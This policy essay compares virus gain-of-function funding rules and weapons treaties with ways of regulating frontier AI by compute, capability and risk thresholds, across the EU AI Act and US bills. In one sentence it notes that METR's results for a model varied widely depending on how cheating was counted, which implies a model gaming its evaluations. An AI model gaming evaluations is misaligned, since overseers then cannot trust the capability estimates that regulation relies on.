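In 2011 two laboratories reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Some scientists thought the work would help the world prepare for a pandemic, and others feared that it could start one. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding certain experiments of this kind. Since then, it has several times changed which experiments it restricts.

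| Year | Policy | Pathogens covered | Property that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Pause on funding | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | The experiment is likely to make the virus more harmful to mammals, or more contagious through the air |
| 2017 | Pause replaced by expert review | Any | The result is likely to spread widely among people and make them seriously ill |
| 2024 | New policy, due to start in May 2025 | A list of agents, plus any with pandemic potential | For listed agents, nine kinds of worrying result; for the others, greater danger |
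| 2025 | Executive order pausing funding again until there is a new policy | Any infectious agent or toxin | More harmful or more contagious, with serious consequences for society |

A list of viruses is easy to apply, but the 2014 list left out Ebola and Nipah. A rule that describes properties instead avoids this gap, but it requires someone to predict an experiment's result before it is done, and the first prediction usually comes from the scientist applying for the grant.

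Even a finished experiment can be hard to classify. In 2022, researchers at Boston University combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an early strain of the COVID-19 virus. The hybrid killed 80% of infected mice, while Omicron caused only mild illness, so the researchers seemed to have made a virus more dangerous. The university pointed out that the early strain killed all of the mice, so the hybrid was less dangerous than one of its parents. Both comparisons were accurate, and the policy was unclear about which parent to use as the baseline.

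Legislators restricting AI face the same choice between listing models and describing abilities. The 2024 virus policy used both a list and a description, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. An AI law could likewise list the models that need special care today and cover new ones with a rule about expected abilities. That rule would need a stated baseline, and the fixed dates used by Anthropic and OpenAI are a sensible example to follow. It would also help if the person predicting the abilities did not work for the developer.

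The 2014 funding pause shows that a temporary halt can end. It lasted a little over three years, until officials had written a review procedure to replace it. But few projects went through the review, and the government paused funding again in 2025, which suggests that setting a condition for ending a pause is easier than finding a replacement that satisfies people.

### Where the comparison fails

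Inspectors can watch a country burn a tonne of mustard gas, but they cannot establish that a company has deleted every copy of a model. The Chemical Weapons Convention's quantity test is also meaningless for model weights, because one copy is enough to make a million more. The test would make more sense for the chips that run the copies, which inspectors can count.

Abilities can also appear in a model without anyone planning them, whereas building a 300-kilotonne bomb takes deliberate effort. The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a narrow exception for unplanned results. A plant that makes a Schedule 1 chemical as an unavoidable by-product does not count as a weapons factory if the chemical is at most 3% of its output and the plant accepts inspection. Legislators could make a similar exception for a general-purpose model that turns out to be good at hacking, if its developer reports the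 skill and accepts supervision. However, a chemical plant can separate and destroy its by-product, while a developer has no reliable way to remove one ability from a model and leave the rest intact.

The two nuclear treaties restrained governments, which owned the weapons and had no customers for them. Chemical companies have customers, but few of them want nerve gas. AI companies, however, sell some of the abilities that people want to limit. For example, a model that finds flaws in software is useful to both a bank's security team and a thief. Companies will therefore resist a limit on that ability much more strongly than the chemical industry resisted a ban on weapons it did not want to sell.

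Governments also have less influence over AI companies than over virologists. Most of the virus experiments depended on public grants, so officials could stop them by withholding money. Leading AI developers raise billions from private investors, so a government would have to use licences, liability or control over chips instead. But inspecting AI companies could be easier than inspecting the chemical industry, which has thousands of plants. Only a handful of companies can train a frontier model, and inspectors could realistically visit all of them as long as training one still takes a very large data centre.

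## How the targets are combined in law and in proposals

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines a ban defined by purpose with lists of chemicals that inspectors can look for. AI laws and bills also combine targets, and how well a combination works depends on how its parts connect.

### Three thresholds with different jobs

Koessler and colleagues propose using three measures together. Training compute comes first, because a developer knows it before the run starts. It is used to choose which models get extra scrutiny and early precautions such as better security. Capability tests then determine whether the developer has to add safeguards or stop. The third measure is risk, estimated as the likelihood of a given amount of harm. A regulator or company compares the estimate with a risk threshold, the most risk it will accept.

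Other industries already have risk thresholds. American aviation rules allow no more than one failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing per billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's yearly chance of killing a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

For AI, Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. Suppose a government will accept at most one extra biological attack per 1,000 years due to a model, and expects 20 groups a year to attempt an attack with the model's help. The model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most 0.001 ÷ 20, or 0.005 percentage points. If safeguards would stop nine in ten groups from using the model, the limit rises to 0.05 percentage points. The capability threshold would be the level of biological skill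 at which experts expect a model to exceed that limit.

Nobody can measure an effect that small, and the limit would halve if there were really 40 groups. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates become more reliable.

One argument for combining compute, capability and risk estimates is that each has a different weakness, so none can replace the others. Compute can be measured early but is a poor indicator of danger. Capability is a better one, but it leaves out how many people want to misuse a model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society can defend itself. Risk estimates include all of this but are the least reliable, partly because there have been few incidents to learn from. In addition, companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about possible attackers.

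A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate experts about each stage of an attack, such as having the idea, obtaining the pathogen and releasing it. This makes it harder for any one expert to steer the overall estimate.

The case for this division of labour has held up fairly well since 2024, but the advantage of capability tests over risk estimates now seems smaller. Koessler and colleagues thought the tests were significantly less uncertain, but METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to over 270 depending on how METR counted cheating.

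### The EU's layers

The EU AI Act bans some uses, imposes duties on high-risk uses, and places separate duties on developers of the most capable models. A single model can fall under all three. For example, a developer that trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^25 operations has to notify the Commission and assess the model's risks. If a call centre uses the model to infer customers' emotions from their voices, that is a high-risk use, with duties from December 2027. If the call centre uses it to infer its employees' emotions in the same way, it breaks the ban in Article 5.

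The Act also contains all three measures that Koessler and colleagues describe: compute, capabilities and risk. A model is presumed to belong in the top category based on its compute, but the underlying standard is whether it has "high-impact capabilities". They note that under Article 9 the remaining risk of a high-risk system must be "judged to be acceptable", and that under Article 56 risk management for the top models must be proportionate to the severity and probability of harm. Neither article sets a numerical limit, so companies and regulators have to decide case by case how much risk is too much.

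The Act's layers mostly operate in parallel, since Article 5 applies whatever a model's size. Only the duties on general-purpose models follow the sequence Koessler and colleagues recommend, which uses compute as the first filter.

### The Sanders-Casar layers

The Sanders-Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and systems with precursor traits, both defined mainly by what a system can do. It would also place a temporary pause on models above 10^25 operations, after which developers would need approval from a new department.

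During the pause, whether a developer could continue would depend only on compute. Koessler and colleagues argue against using compute this way because it is too poor a proxy for risk. The sponsors could reply that the new department would not yet have the staff or rules to test anything, so only a crude filter would be available. That is a reasonable defence of a short pause, but it gets weaker the longer the department takes. Once approvals began, the bill would be closer to the layered design.

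Casar, one of the bill's sponsors, has described one of its layers in two ways. He said on a press call that the bill prohibits using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons, according to Common Dreams. In a release that Orlando Advocate reprinted, he said it would halt "the capacity to develop biochemical weapons". The first describes a limit on use, which would punish a terrorist but not restrict the model. The second describes a limit on capability, which could make a drug company's model illegal even if nobody had misused it. The bill's list of precursor traits fits the second description better.

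### Five cases under each target

The table applies one version of each target to the five test cases. "Covered" means the rule applies to the case, whether it imposes a ban or only duties. The distilled model took 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train and is nearly as capable as its teacher. The biological model resembles Evo 2. The last column assumes the agents run on models at least as strong as GPT-5.6 Sol, as in July 2026.

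| Target and version | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5 | Distilled small model | Narrow biological model | Many agents in a company test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named model: more powerful than GPT-4 | Covered | Covered | Disputed | Not covered | Covered |
| Current best: matches the most advanced models of September 2026 | Covered | Not covered | Disputed | Not covered | Covered |
| Superintelligence: Sanders-Casar definition as introduced | Disputed | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
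| AI that builds AI: Amodei's speed limit | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Capability red line: serious cyberattacks or help with weapons of mass destruction | Covered | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed | Covered |
| Compute threshold: 10^25 | Covered | Covered | Not covered | Not covered | Disputed |
| Compute cap: 10^24 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
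| Compute cap: 10^27 | Disputed | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Disputed |
| Prohibited use: Article 5 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Article 5 covers none of the five cases because none involves a listed purpose. The 10^24 cap covers all five but would also stop a lot of harmless work.

**The distilled model under the compute threshold (not covered).** This helps explain the "disputed" entry in the row above. Determining whether the distilled model crosses a red line requires testing, and a developer below the threshold may have no duty to test unless the Commission designates the model.

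**The biological model under the red line (disputed).** The wording of a red line on weapons of mass destruction may determine whether it covers this model. A model that designs genetic sequences helps mainly with the first stage of an attack, and somebody still has to make the pathogen and spread it. An expert with a laboratory might get dangerous help from it while a novice got none. OpenAI's threshold for helping novices would probably not cover such a model, but a rule against helping anyone might. The Sanders-Casar list of precursors could cover it too.

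The wait in Amodei's proposed speed limit applies when a company uses a new model to improve later ones. The July test measured the agents' hacking skill, which is safety work, and the proposal would probably exempt such work even if its results fed into later models. The limit would therefore have let OpenAI run the test on the first day. Two other parts of Amodei's plan, a risk assessment before internal use and evaluators inside the company, might have caught the problem.

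### When the first filter misses

In a sequence of layers, later tests cannot correct the first filter's omissions. Suppose that the compute filter catches a share a of the dangerous models, and that the capability test catches a share b of those it examines. The two together catch

a × b.

If a is 70% and b is 80%, they catch 56%, which is worse than either layer alone. If every model faced both layers and either one could trigger safeguards, the share would be

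1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b),

or 94%, provided that the two layers make their mistakes independently.

The reason not to use the "either" rule is that it burdens more harmless models. If the filter wrongly selects 10% of them and the test independently fails 5%, the "either" rule burdens 14.5% of harmless models, while testing only the models the filter selects burdens 0.5%. The "either" rule would also require testing every model, which no regulator could afford.

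A less burdensome compromise is to keep the sequence but add other ways to trigger it, such as the Commission's power to designate models. A law could also include triggers for models trained on the genomes of dangerous viruses, or for large groups of agents working together in a test. Each new trigger would cover a case that compute misses, but officials would have to define it and keep it up to date.

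### Several enforcers

Gaps can appear when different bodies enforce different layers. In the EU, national authorities enforce most of Article 5, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. An official who finds a manipulative chatbot in a shop may have no information about the model it runs on, and the AI Office may never hear about the chatbot. Regulators can also interpret the same ban differently, as the Italian case of Myndoor showed.

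Estimating risk requires the most cooperation. Koessler and colleagues note that information about different types of risk may be spread across government departments, so an agency that tests a model's hacking skill might have to ask an intelligence service how many attackers could use it.

The Sanders-Casar bill would reduce the problem by giving most of the work to one department. Sanders and Casar say the department would monitor frontier systems "at all stages of the lifecycle" and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. But a president who wanted weak enforcement could get it by appointing one person, whereas in the EU some national authorities might act even if others did nothing.

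### Who can move the lines?

Every layer goes out of date, and the power to update it is often in different hands.

| Line | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The Commission, by delegated act | The legislature, after advice from the Department of Technology | The head of the new department, every year |
| Capability line | Moves with the most advanced models; the Commission can designate individual models | Large companies set their own in their safety frameworks | Presumably Congress |
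| List of banned uses | EU lawmakers, by amending the Act | None | No separate list |

California's compute threshold is the slowest to change, because every change needs a new bill. This protects developers from sudden changes, but it also means the state cannot respond quickly to a model like DeepSeek-R1. California also leaves companies in charge of the capability line, which creates a conflict of interest.

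The European Commission can act faster, and it can designate single models without moving the threshold for everyone. Changing the list of banned uses takes longer because it requires a new law. Even so, the ban on AI-made intimate images began to apply about ten months after the Commission started investigating Grok.

The Sanders-Casar bill gives the most power over compute to one official. Unless the bill limits the size of adjustments, that official could raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^27, which would exempt every model whose compute Epoch AI has estimated and so end most of the pause without a vote. Lowering it to 10^23 would stop far more research. But the definition of superintelligence and the list of precursors in the bill's permanent ban would be hard to change.

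S. 2938, the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill, divides the power to change its target between the Energy Secretary and Congress. According to the summary on Congress Docket, the secretary could apparently propose dropping compute altogether, which would help if compute stopped being a useful measure.

To reduce the number of updates, Schuett and colleagues suggest that lawmakers begin mostly with principles, such as a duty to develop frontier models safely, under close oversight by regulators and third parties. More specific rules would follow as regulators gained expertise. Their approach assumes that regulators are better at judging companies' practices than at writing detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what is legal. Such uncertainty is unsuitable in criminal bans, so the Sanders-Casar bill, which carries prison sentences, needs more precise lines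 than the EU Act's duties do.

### What a rival state could check

A treaty partner could check compute limits best, because inspectors can count chips. It could also test some capabilities without permission by buying access to a released model or downloading published weights. It could not test a model that a company kept internal, and a released product's safeguards might hide what the unrestricted version can do.

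A foreign government would have the most trouble checking limits on uses. It can buy a suspicious app and try it, but it cannot see how another country's police or intelligence services use AI. A treaty between rivals could therefore cover computing power, with each country using its own laws to limit capabilities and uses. But in the July incident, China would have learned nothing from limits on computing power alone about how OpenAI was running its test.
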